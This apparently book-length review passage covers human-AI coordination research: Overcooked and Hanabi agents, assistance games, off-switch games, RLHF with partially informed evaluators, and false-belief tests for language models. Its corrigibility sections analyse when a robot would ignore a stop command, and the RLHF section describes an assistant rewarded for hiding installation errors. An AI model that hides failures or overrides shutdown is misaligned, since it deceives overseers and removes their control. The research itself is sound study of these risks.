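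### Cooking with a copy of oneself

ToMnet only observes, but an agent that works with others also has to decide what to do. The usual way to train such agents is self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. Self-play has produced programs that beat human experts at Go and other competitive games. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, argued that it would work less well for cooperation, because an opponent's unexpected mistake helps the agent while a partner's hurts them both. In their example, an agent picks a branch of a game that is worth 8 if its partner then makes the best move, but the partner makes the other move and they get 1.

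To test this, they built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and carry it on a dish to the serving point. Both receive the same reward for each soup. The five kitchen layouts pose different problems. In one, the cooks keep bumping into each other, and in another, neither can make soup alone.

Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each layout and trained a network to imitate the players. They then trained one agent by self-play, a second with a population of other agents, and a third with the imitation of a human player as its partner. Sixty people each played all five layouts with one of these agents. The agent trained with the human model did better than both others in three layouts and about as well as the better of them in the other two. The overall difference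 was statistically significant (F(2, 224) = 6.49, p < 0.01), though smaller than in simulations with an artificial human partner.

The failures were often simple. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only one and stood waiting for its soup while the human filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents trained with other agents usually expected everyone to go round in one particular direction, and kept colliding with the human until the human gave way. People learned to do this, and Carroll and colleagues think this is one reason the self-play agents did better with them than in the simulations.

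The third agent does not obviously have theory of mind. The imitation network maps situations directly to moves, without representing goals or beliefs, and the agent used it only as a practice partner. Carroll and colleagues also considered whether the agent did well just because a clumsy, unpredictable partner had exposed it to a wider range of situations. They thought this unlikely, partly because population training should also widen the range but did not solve the problem.

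Later work makes that explanation more plausible. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) added situations to the training that an agent might encounter with an unknown partner. They concluded that most failures with new partners in *Overcooked* come from unfamiliar situations rather than a deeper problem of coordination, and that the original game is therefore a poor test of coordination. Carroll and colleagues had also suggested training one agent on many layouts, since self-play might then produce more general habits. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) took a similar approach, training agents only in self-play but across many environments. These agents cooperated successfully with new artificial partners and with people. Self-play in a single kitchen prepares agents poorly for working with people, but more varied training may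 solve this without a model of humans.

### Inferring which job a partner is doing

A cook who sees a partner heading for the tomatoes can go and deal with the lettuce. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Too many cooks*, built this ability into an algorithm called Bayesian Delegation, which applies inverse planning to teamwork. It divides a recipe into subtasks, such as chopping the tomato or putting the lettuce on a plate, and lists every way of allocating the cooks to the subtasks currently available. With two cooks and two subtasks there are four allocations, including the two in which both cooks work on the same thing. After each step, the algorithm updates the probability of every allocation:

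P(allocation | history) ∝ P(allocation) × Π P(actions at time t | situation at time t, allocation)

The product runs over all the steps so far. The algorithm calculates the probability of a cook's action under an allocation by planning that cook's subtask and applying the softmax rule. The prior favours subtasks that can be finished quickly. The agent then chooses the most probable allocation and plans its next move accordingly. If the allocation puts both cooks on one subtask, the agent plans for both and carries out its own half.

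The agent also infers its own role from the shared history, ignoring what it privately intended a moment ago. Two agents that do this start from the same evidence, so they tend to settle on the same allocation of roles without communicating.

Wang and colleagues compared the algorithm with four simpler agents in nine combinations of kitchen and recipe. One kept the same prior but never updated it based on others' actions. Another updated its probabilities but started with all allocations equally likely. A third could not represent two cooks sharing a subtask. The fourth, the greedy agent, ignored its partner's plans. The table shows the average number of steps, so lower is better. The last column shows the results when each agent was paired with the other four types.

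| Agent | Two of a kind | Three of a kind | With other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 | 48.3 |
| No updating | 37.6 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| Equal starting probabilities | 50.4 | 56.8 | 48.8 |
| No shared subtasks | 71.6 | 67.2 | 62.5 |
| Greedy | 71.1 | 75.9 | 63.4 |

The largest gains come from the ability to represent joint work and, when all the agents are of the same type, from a sensible prior. Updating beliefs by watching partners saves only about two steps with two cooks, but almost seven with three. It also matters more for some recipes, such as salad, which can be assembled in three orders. When a counter divides the kitchen so that neither cook can do everything, both must settle on the same order. Agents that never update do this only by luck. They can also get stuck with one holding a plate and the other the lettuce, each waiting for the other to put something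 down.

The researchers also showed 45 people scenes of two agents cooking and asked which subtask each agent was doing. Bayesian Delegation matched their answers better than the four alternatives did. Because the participants only watched, the study does not show how well people would cook with the algorithm. The algorithm also relies on a hand-written list of subtasks, and an agent using it can't yet tell when its own part of a shared job is finished.

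### What a hint means in Hanabi

In *Overcooked* both cooks can see the whole kitchen, but in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, each player sees everyone's cards except her own. The team builds five stacks, one for each colour, by playing cards in the right order, and can score at most 25. Players can give a limited number of hints about the colours or numbers of each other's cards, and lose a life when they play a wrong card.

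Suppose a player's partner tells her that one of her cards is green. The hint literally means only that, but her partner has few hints to give and chose this one, so he may well have meant that the card is playable. Say that one in three of the green cards she might be holding is playable, and that her partner has a 90% chance of giving this hint if hers is playable and a 10% chance if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the card is playable with probability 0.82, and she should probably play it. If her partner gives hints without regard to whether a card is playable, the probability is still one in three, and the team will usually lose a life if she plays it.

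Agents that learn Hanabi by self-play develop private codes. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a "blue" hint that tells the partner to play the leftmost card. The code works perfectly between agents that trained together, but a stranger has no way of guessing it. The agents read the intentions behind a partner's moves only if the partner uses the same code.

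Researchers call the ability to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, without any practice together, zero-shot coordination. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, pursue it by controlling how much an agent reads into its partner's moves. Their method uses two policies. The agent interprets everything that has happened so far as if all players had been following a fixed policy π₀, but plans on the assumption that all players will follow the new policy π₁ from now on. The value of a position for player i is then

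V(τᵢ) = E[V^π₁(τ)], with τ drawn from B_π₀(τᵢ)

Here τᵢ is what the player has observed, τ is a full history of the game including the hidden cards, and B_π₀ is the probability of each such history if everyone had followed π₀ so far.

In the basic version, π₀ chooses moves at random. A random player is as likely to give the green hint about a useless card as about a playable one, so the agent learns only that the card is green. It still learns to give helpful hints, because it expects its partner to make good use of the facts from then on. An agent trained to play with a random partner would not learn to give hints, because it would expect its partner to ignore them.

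Hu and colleagues can then use the finished policy as the new π₀ and repeat the process. At this second level, the agent assumes that its partner's past moves were sensible attempts to share useful facts. If the partner passes up a move that looks good, the agent infers that the partner probably knows something it doesn't. Each repetition adds a layer of reasoning, so the designer can choose the depth. They also proved that the method produces a single policy for a given π₀, so two teams that train separately should play compatibly.

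The basic agent scored 20.92 out of 25 when playing with its own kind, so a team can earn most of the points in Hanabi without inferring anything from a hint beyond what it literally says. The higher-level agents cooperated better with unfamiliar agents, including one trained to imitate human players. None of these agents has to work out who its partner is, because they all reason as if the same imaginary player had made the past moves.

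*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) compared two Hanabi agents built with human data with experts who had each played for more than 500 hours. Both agents did better than the experts when paired with a wide range of human strangers. The agents tended to do better with less skilled partners, while the experts kept a clear lead with other experts, although each of these groups had played only a few games. Experts usually play with people they know and refine their conventions together, which probably helps less with a stranger.

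Experiments with people are expensive and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, trained agents on a large set of human Hanabi games to stand in for human players. Other researchers can test their own agents with these stand-ins through a controlled service. The team released only 3,079 games for training, to encourage methods that need little human data.

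### Practising with varied partners

A new agent can also prepare for strangers by practising with many different partners. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes the main ways of producing these partners. Fictitious Co-Play trains several pairs of agents from different random starting points and keeps copies from the beginning, middle and end of training, so that the new agent meets beginners as well as experts. Maximum-entropy training pushes the partners to behave less predictably as a group. A third method gives each partner its own random bonuses, which imitate personal habits. The new agent then learns a single policy that works well with all of them.

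Agents trained this way can coordinate successfully with people. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with four agents in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only the agent trained on deliberately different conventions scored higher than an expert human partner (p = 0.045). In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played with agents that had practised with varied and often clumsy partners. The paper reports robust coordination across five layouts and fewer physical conflicts, although the agents generally scored lower with people than with artificial partners.

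A team can score well because the human adapted to the agent, as Carroll's participants did by stepping aside. Some studies therefore also ask the human partners whether the agent adapted to them. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 participants each played with six agents and rated whether each agent had adapted to them and how often it got in their way.

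The partners used in training also need to have different preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, where a human player dislikes onions and fetches only tomatoes. An agent trained with Fictitious Co-Play added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless. Its training partners had differed in skill and style, but they all tried to maximise the same score, so the agent had never trained with a partner that had its own preferences.

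*PopGen* (2026) found a similar weakness in how agents divide labour. When an artificial partner plated and served soup but never fetched an onion, a self-play agent did almost nothing and put no onions in the pot. Agents from Fictitious Co-Play and maximum-entropy training also kept to plating and did little when the partner was already doing it. An agent trained on partners that differed in more meaningful ways put in about five onions per episode.

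### When a model of the partner is worth having

Many of these results come from kitchens where there is little to infer about a partner. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) points out that the five standard *Overcooked* layouts contain only onions and allow only one recipe, so the only uncertainty is the partner's position and destination. It proposes a kitchen with three recipes, where the cooks often lose sight of each other. An agent has to infer the intended recipe from what is in the pot and which ingredients its partner fetches. Gessler and colleagues also designed new layouts, in which experience of every situation is not enough because the partners have to agree on how to work together while they play.

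Even then, the agent may not need a separate component for modelling its partner. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary network with a memory and rewarded it only for the rate of soup production. Its partners differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve soup, and the agent could decide at every step which job its partner did. It delivered more soup with unfamiliar partners than an agent without memory or one trained with a single partner. It also tended to give partners the job they were faster at.

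The researchers then used probes, simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activity. The probes identified a partner's speeds from the agent's memory more accurately as the episode went on. They did much worse on an agent that had met the same variety of partners but could not assign jobs. A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the agent's choice of jobs is better evidence that it relied on what it had learned. All the partners were artificial, and speed is simpler to model than a goal or a belief.

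An explicit model brings back the drawbacks of inverse planning, which this kind of agent avoids, and a wrong model can be worse than none. In Carroll's simulations, a planning agent did well when it had an exact model of its partner, but got stuck in loops when the model was slightly wrong. However, an explicit model needs no training with partners, and a person can inspect it to see why the agent acted as it did.

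On this evidence, explicitly modelling the partner was worth the effort when the best move depended on which of several possible plans the partner had chosen, and when the partner's actions revealed that plan early enough to be useful. The divided salad kitchen is the clearest example. In the standard onion kitchens, broader training seems to achieve much of the same benefit. To settle whether explicit modelling helps with human partners, researchers would need to compare an agent that has an explicit model with an equally well-trained agent that lacks one, in a kitchen where people can want different soups.

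## Helping a person whose goal has to be inferred

The two cooks in *Overcooked* share a reward, and both know that it is for soup. A helper usually starts without that knowledge, because only the person it helps knows what she wants. Designers often avoid this problem by giving the machine a fixed reward or an instruction, but a reward can go wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot earns points for cleaning up dirt. Its best policy is to dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up again. The designer wanted a clean floor but rewarded cleaning up dirt, which only tends to go with having a clean floor.

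Instructions go wrong because people leave out what they expect the listener to work out. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) describe someone who puts three plates on a dinner table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?" She wants three of each, but a helper that considers only the sentence has to guess the number. More exact instructions would prevent only the misunderstandings she thinks of in advance.

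### The assistance game

An assistance game is a model of helping in which person and machine share one reward, and only the person knows what it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced it under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. It has four parts:

- the situations s that can arise, the actions aᴴ open to the person and aᴿ open to the machine, and the probability of each next situation given both actions
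- the possible goals θ, with prior probabilities that both players know
- a reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the goal and is the same for both players
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less

At the start, the person learns θ and the machine does not. From then on, both see the situation and each other's actions. The best pair of policies maximises the expected total reward:

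E[Σ γᵗ · R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ)]

The machine's objective is always to help the person achieve her goal, whatever that turns out to be, without adopting her desires as its own. If a robot learns from watching her morning routine that she wants coffee, it should bring her some, but it should not want coffee itself. This objective is an assumption of the model. A later section discusses the separate question of whether understanding people makes a system care about them.

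The machine can't observe θ, so it has to use inverse planning to infer from her actions how probable each value of θ is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the machine can act optimally if it knows these probabilities and the current situation. Given a fixed model of the person, the machine's problem is a POMDP, like the student's search for a food truck, except that the hidden fact is her goal.

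The alien in the maze experiments moved as if nobody were watching, but a person in an assistance game gains when the robot correctly infers her goal, so she has a reason to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person and a robot who make paperclips and staples. The person first makes two items, in any mix. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to her, and each staple 1 − θ.

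Suppose the robot initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and hers is 0.52, a very slight preference for paperclips. If she considers only the first round, she makes two paperclips. The robot then infers that θ is above 0.5, with an average of 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04 in the first round, but the robot infers that she has no preference and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her.

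The inference the robot should draw also depends on how it thinks she chooses. If it expects her to act as if she were alone, two paperclips mean that θ is above 0.5. If it expects her to teach, they mean that θ is above about 0.55, because with a weaker preference she would have made one of each. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a distinctive feature of assistance games is that what the machine learns from a single action depends on the person's entire policy.

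### When to act, ask or wait

Uncertainty about the goal gives a helper a reason to ask. In the office kitchen from the section on inverse planning, somebody has swapped the tea and the coffee, and a colleague who may not know this walks to the left shelf. A helper wants to fetch her drink. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one is worth −1. Asking first is worth 0.7, because she gets the right drink but has to answer a question.

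The observer who allowed for a false belief gave tea a probability of 0.74. A helper with this model expects 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48 from handing over tea, so it is better to ask. The observer who assumed that she knew about the swap gave coffee a probability of 0.90. A helper with that model expects 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 from handing over coffee, so it doesn't ask. By the better model's probabilities, handing over coffee is worth 0.26 − 0.74 = −0.48 on average.

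In general, a helper should ask if

Σ P(θ) · max U(a, θ) − c > max Σ P(θ) · U(a, θ)

Here U(a, θ) is the value of action a if the goal is θ, c is the value lost by asking the question, and each maximum is over the actions. On the left, the helper learns the goal before picking an action, while on the right it has to pick one action for all the possible goals. In the kitchen example c is 0.3, so the helper should ask unless it is more than 85% sure of the drink. If a helper is certain of the goal, as a machine with a fixed reward is from the start, the two sides differ only by c and it never asks.

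The second helper in the kitchen did not model her belief, so it became too confident to ask the question that would have revealed its mistake.

Waiting can be even better than asking at once. The helper that models the colleague's belief can predict what it would learn from her next move after she sees what is on the left shelf. There is a 69% chance that she will turn to the right shelf, which would raise the probability of tea to 0.96, and the helper would then fetch tea without asking. If she stays, the probability of coffee would be 0.76, and the helper should still ask. The expected value of waiting is 0.86 before any penalty for the delay, so waiting is better than asking at once if that penalty is less than about 0.16.

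### Accepting correction

When a person tells a machine to stop, she also gives it information about her goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models this case with a robot that is considering an action but does not know U, the action's value to the person. The robot can bypass her control and act, switch itself off (worth 0), or let her decide. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), she knows U. If she allows good actions and stops bad ones, letting her decide is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than the value of acting, E[U], or of switching off, 0.

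Suppose the kitchen helper is about to hand over the tea. Going ahead is worth 0.48. Letting her decide whether to stop the helper is worth 0.74, because she accepts the tea if she wants it and otherwise loses nothing. If she makes the right decision only with probability r, letting her decide is worth 0.74r − 0.26(1 − r), or r − 0.26. This is more than 0.48 only if r is above 0.74. With these payoffs, the helper should accept correction when she is more likely than it is to be right about the drink.

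*The Off-Switch Game* likewise derives the robot's incentive to accept correction from the assumptions that the person is somewhat rational and that the robot is uncertain about what she wants. The incentive therefore weakens as the robot becomes more confident, even if its confidence is misplaced. The helper that gave coffee a probability of 0.90 would accept correction only from someone who is right more than 90% of the time.

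The person may also lack information that the machine has. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), each player may know only part of the situation. Imagine that the colleague wants tea and the helper reaches for the right shelf, where the tea now is. She thinks that shelf holds coffee, so she tells it to stop. If the helper took this as evidence about her taste, it would conclude that she doesn't want tea. If it inferred her false belief, it would understand the objection, but by the calculation above it should then ignore her. This is troubling because a machine with a wrong model of her beliefs would reason the same way. Here the helper would do much better to tell her about the swap.

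Another response is to treat a stop command as more than evidence about what the person wants. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds an explicit shutdown instruction to the assistance game. The design should keep the machine from either blocking or causing its own shutdown, while still letting it work effectively when nobody is shutting it down. Because the command is meant as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the task, the machine should stop even when it is confident that the person has misunderstood what it is doing.

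### Reading instructions and actions together

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built a helper that uses both what a person says and what she does as evidence of her goal. They call it CLIPS, for cooperative language-guided inverse plan search. It assumes that she has a plan for both of them, carries out her own part, and sometimes mentions a few important steps. CLIPS works as follows:

1. For each possible goal, it plans how the two of them would reach that goal together, using the softmax rule to allow for mistakes.
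2. It makes a goal more probable if the plan for it predicts the person's moves.
3. When she speaks, it lists short commands that would summarise part of each plan. A language model estimates how likely she would be to phrase each command in the words she used, and CLIPS updates the goals accordingly.
4. It chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the goals by their probability.

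In the second step, CLIPS ignores its own moves. The plans include moves for the helper, so a helper that had been standing still could otherwise treat its own inaction as evidence that the person wants something she can get without help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that some earlier systems could make this error.

CLIPS was tested on 30 puzzles in which a person wants one of four gems. Many of the gems are behind locked doors, and each door needs a key of the same colour as the door. The person takes some steps and gives one instruction. In one puzzle she asks for a red key when there are three, and CLIPS infers from her route which one she needs. In another she asks for one red key but needs two, and CLIPS fetches both. In a third she asks CLIPS to unlock a red door when there are two. CLIPS can't determine whether she wants the blue gem or the green one, so it unlocks the door that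 leads to both.

The table compares CLIPS with versions of it that use only words or only actions, a helper that takes the instruction literally, and GPT-4V, a 2023 language model that accepts images. A hundred people also judged 15 puzzles each.

| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Share of the right keys and doors chosen | Length of plan (CLIPS = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
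| People | 0.67 | 0.85 | – |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.83 | 1.26 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.40 | 1.68 |
| Literal instruction | – | 0.54 | 1.55 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.37 | – |

Guessing among four gems would give the true goal a probability of 0.25, so the actions alone revealed little, but adding them to the words raised the probability from 0.55 to 0.74. The results were similar on 25 problems in a simulated household, where CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from words alone and 0.25 from actions alone. Its choices of help in the gem puzzles also correlated at 0.96 with people's average choices. The GPT-4V result is weak evidence about current models.

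These tests favoured CLIPS because the person was simulated by a program that followed a joint plan to the goal, which is how CLIPS assumes people behave. CLIPS also has to consider each possible goal, which is feasible when the goal is one of four gems but not for most goals people have.

CLIPS also can't ask questions. Its fourth step compares actions as if the goal would become known immediately afterwards, so the calculation gives no value to learning the goal. In the kitchen, it would simply hand over the tea. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a future version should consider what it might learn when it plans, as the helper above did when it worked out the value of waiting.

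### Helping to build a house

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier studies had used fewer than 20. A person builds a house in a simplified version of the video game *Minecraft*, and her goal is a blueprint that only she can see. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1.

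Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the helper by ordinary trial and error. Most of its early guesses were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to do almost nothing. It built a little more when they rewarded it only for blocks it placed itself. But they warn that a helper with this reward might learn to keep the person from building so that it could place the blocks instead.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. A neural network predicts which type of block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. It also estimates how promising the current state is and which moves are worth considering. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess, then uses these predictions to simulate the results of different moves.

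Training a helper requires a simulated person, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Two were trained only for reward, on the assumption that people act almost optimally. These two completed about 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people completed 42%. A network that imitated recordings of five people completed only 17%, because its small errors added up. The most realistic simulation combined imitation with planning and completed 44%. Laidlaw and colleagues then tested each helper with all eight simulations, and the helpers trained with the two near-optimal ones did worst.

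With the realistic simulation, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house and reduced the person's placements and removals from 245 to 179. A helper trained to imitate a human expert reduced them only to 241. Sixteen real participants then each built a house alone and with three different helpers, in random order. They rated each helper's helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitation-trained helper 1.7 and an expert human 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05).

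Participants were particularly impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. In one case it had built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. It had not been told how high the walls should be, but the broken block was good evidence of the intended height.

This is strong evidence that assistance games can work with a huge number of goals, but the game leaves out other difficulties of helping. The person has an exact blueprint, and both players can see the whole building site, so the helper never has to allow for a false belief. The two also communicate only through their actions. Laidlaw and colleagues propose applying the method to language models by treating each message as an action. A simulated user would have a task that the assistant can't see, and a second language model would judge whether the assistant had completed it.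 The reward would depend on the whole conversation, so the assistant would benefit from asking clarifying questions.

### Preferences and mistakes

All these helpers rely on some assumption about how a person's goals lead to her actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a machine can't infer this assumption from behaviour alone. They model a person as a reward function R, which describes what she wants, and a planner p, which turns R into a policy π. The planner contains all her rationality and biases. The machine has to find a planner and a reward function that fit her behaviour, so that p(R) = π.

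Every reward function fits the person's behavior, since for any reward function R there is a planner that ignores R and always produces her policy π. More observation would not help, because the proof already assumes that the machine knows what she would do in every situation.

Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not work here, because three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

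- She wants nothing, and this is just how she behaves.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at every moment, and she is perfectly rational.
- She wants the opposite of what she does, and she always makes the worst choice.

Each adds almost nothing to a description of her behaviour, while a realistic account of her preferences and biases would add a great deal. Any realistic account also has an opposite that fits the same behaviour and is similarly complex. For example, the colleague may like tea and usually go where she thinks it is, or she may hate tea and usually do what she thinks will turn out worst. This part of the argument is less formal than the first, because the complexity of an explanation depends on the language used to write it down.

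Armstrong and Mindermann propose building in what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about preferences or planning that behaviour can't establish. People often agree about when somebody is being irrational, which suggests that they already share such assumptions. The softmax rule is also a normative assumption, and as long as β is positive, it excludes the tea-hater who picks the worst option. The proof is therefore a serious objection to a machine meant to learn human values purely by watching, but not to a helper that starts with reasonable assumptions about people.

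The assumptions can still be wrong. Suppose the colleague is trying to give up sugar but takes it out of habit on three mornings in a row. A helper that starts from even odds and assumes she makes the right choice 90% of the time will be 99.9% sure that she wants sugar. Researchers have tried to avoid this kind of error by modelling particular biases, such as overvaluing immediate rewards, and inferring them together with the person's preferences. The helper could also ask her, but trusting what she says over what she does is another normative assumption.

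### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

Developers usually train language models on people's ratings by reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in which people compare pairs of answers or actions. The standard version assumes that a person prefers the first of two action sequences with probability

P(first preferred) = σ(β · (G(first) − G(second)))

Here G is the total reward of a sequence and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). This is the softmax rule for two options. If people see everything that happened, enough comparisons determine G up to a constant, which is sufficient for training.

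*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when human evaluators see only part of an AI's behaviour. In one example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. A working installation is worth 1 and a failed one −1, and an evaluator who sees no errors thinks there is an 80% chance that the installation worked. A failure with hidden errors therefore looks worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 to her, while the same failure with visible errors looks worth −1. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) treats her judgement as the actual value, so it rewards the assistant for hiding the errors.

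Lang and colleagues distinguish two failures that can result, both defined by comparison with the policy that is actually best. In deceptive inflation, the assistant makes the evaluator overestimate its performance more than she would under that policy, for instance by hiding errors. In overjustification, it accepts worse performance to keep her from underestimating it, for instance by filling the screen with unnecessary detail about what it has done. They proved that if what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, a policy that looks best to her but isn't must involve at least one of these failures.

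Lang and colleagues also asked what the developers could recover by treating feedback as evidence of what the evaluator believes. Suppose the developers know that she sees an 80% chance that the installation worked, and that she rated an installation she tested herself at 1. Her rating of 0.6 then gives an equation for the value x of a hidden failure: 0.6 = 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · x. Solving it gives x = −1, so the assistant no longer gains anything by hiding errors. Without the tested installation, the rating would fit other values equally well, such as 0.5 for a working installation and 1 for a hidden failure, and the assistant would then do better to fail. Lang and colleagues showed that such ambiguity disappears in some cases but remains in others, where it can lead to arbitrarily bad results. In small proof-of-concept experiments, modelling the evaluator's limited view improved performance.

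An evaluator is unlikely to have a probability for every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore represent her belief as a list of features she thinks are present. They mention an experiment in which people watched a video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it was holding a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the developers know what the evaluator believed, they can attribute her approval to grasping the ball and train the robot to do that.

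Another of their examples concerns computer code with a security flaw that the evaluator doesn't notice. Suppose valid code is worth 1 to her and a flaw is worth −5. She rates the flawed code at 1, so a method that ignores her belief infers that flaws do no harm. A method that accounts for her missing the flaw infers only that valid code is worth 1. Her ratings still provide no information about the value of flaws, and would fit even a reward function that favours them. But if she also sees a flaw in another piece of valid code and rates it at −4, the method can infer that a flaw is worth −5 despite her mistake about the first piece.

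This work is purely theoretical and requires knowing what the evaluator believed. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify those beliefs exactly. They show that a less precise model of them is enough if it can represent everything the true model can and leaves no ambiguity, and they suggest building it from a large pretrained model.

Ratings alone can't show what the evaluator believes, for much the same reason that behaviour alone can't separate preferences from mistakes. If she approves of an installation with hidden errors, she may think it worked or not care whether it did. Developers could ask her what she thinks happened, at least for a sample of the ratings. If they use a language model to estimate her beliefs instead, every hidden error becomes a false-belief task, because the model has information about the failure and must predict the judgement of someone who doesn't.

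## Giving false-belief tests to language models

Before developers let a language model estimate what an evaluator believes, they need to know how well it does this. False-belief stories are convenient tests because they are already text, each takes a one-word answer, and a model can get through thousands in an afternoon. But a model can also find the right word without considering anyone's beliefs, and most of the work in building a sound test goes into ruling that out.

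### Writing the stories

The stories should be new, because the Sally-Anne story is so common in books and on the web that a model can probably complete it from memory. Researchers call this contamination, meaning that the test or a close copy of it was in the training data. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes a related problem called "training away". Once testers have exposed a model's failures, its developer may update the model on those examples. The paper compares this to a program that "multiplies" by looking up answers in a table and adds a row whenever it gets one wrong, so its score keeps rising but it never learns to multiply. Writing new stories doesn't solve this problem, because the developer of a commercial model can also train on whatever testers type into it. The paper therefore recommends testing openly available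 models, which stay the same from one test to the next.

A new story can still have a familiar plot, and a model may have learned that when a character leaves the room, the answer is the first hiding place. To detect this, the tester writes several versions of each story that differ in one detail. In one such story, Ines puts the projector remote in a drawer, and the model has to predict where she will look for it after lunch.

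| What happens | Where the remote is | Where Ines will look |
|---|---|---|
| Ines goes to lunch, and Tom moves the remote to the cabinet | Cabinet | Drawer |
| Tom moves it to the cabinet while Ines watches, and then she goes to lunch | Cabinet | Cabinet |
| Ines goes to lunch, and Tom moves it to the cabinet and phones to tell her | Cabinet | Cabinet |
| Ines goes to lunch, and Tom borrows the remote and puts it back | Drawer | Drawer |

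Only the first version involves a false belief, and the others are true-belief controls. The tester then swaps "drawer" and "cabinet" throughout, which makes eight versions. The reversed stories show whether a model just tends to answer with one of the two words, which can easily look like understanding. In an example from Hu and colleagues, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model might correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually there.

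The controls also help the tester interpret failures. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) uses true-belief stories as a baseline for this purpose. If a model answers wrongly even when Ines watches the move, it probably has trouble following the story rather than reasoning about false beliefs.

Wording needs similar care. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) used 12 stories in 16 versions each. The versions differ in whether the character sees the move, which place the story mentions first, which it mentions last, and how the final sentence begins. Some end with "John thinks the book is in the" and others with "John looks for the book in the". Both people and models were more likely to name the original hiding place after "thinks", perhaps because writers often use that word for beliefs that may be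 wrong. Always asking what a character thinks will therefore make the false-belief stories a little easier and the controls a little harder.

### Scoring the answers

Each question has two possible answers, so a model that guesses gets half of them right on average. Its chance of getting all eight versions right is (1/2)⁸ = 1/256, or about 0.4%. The next table compares guessing with simple rules that ignore what Ines believes.

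| Rule | Correct answers out of 8 | Complete sets |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a place at random | 4 on average | 1 in 256 |
| Name the place where the remote was at first | 4 | None |
| Name the place where the remote is now | 6 | None |
| Name the place where Ines last saw the remote | 6 | None |
| Name the wrong place if Ines was away when Tom took the remote, and otherwise the right one | 4 | None |

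A model that always names the remote's real position gets six of the eight answers right, although it fails the false-belief story. It scores zero if the tester gives credit only when every answer in a set is right. The rule that Ines will look where she last saw the remote is the one Perner and Ruffman proposed for infants, and here only the phone call reveals that a model is using it. A model could still pass with a longer rule that covers phone calls, so even a perfect score doesn't prove that the model attributes beliefs.

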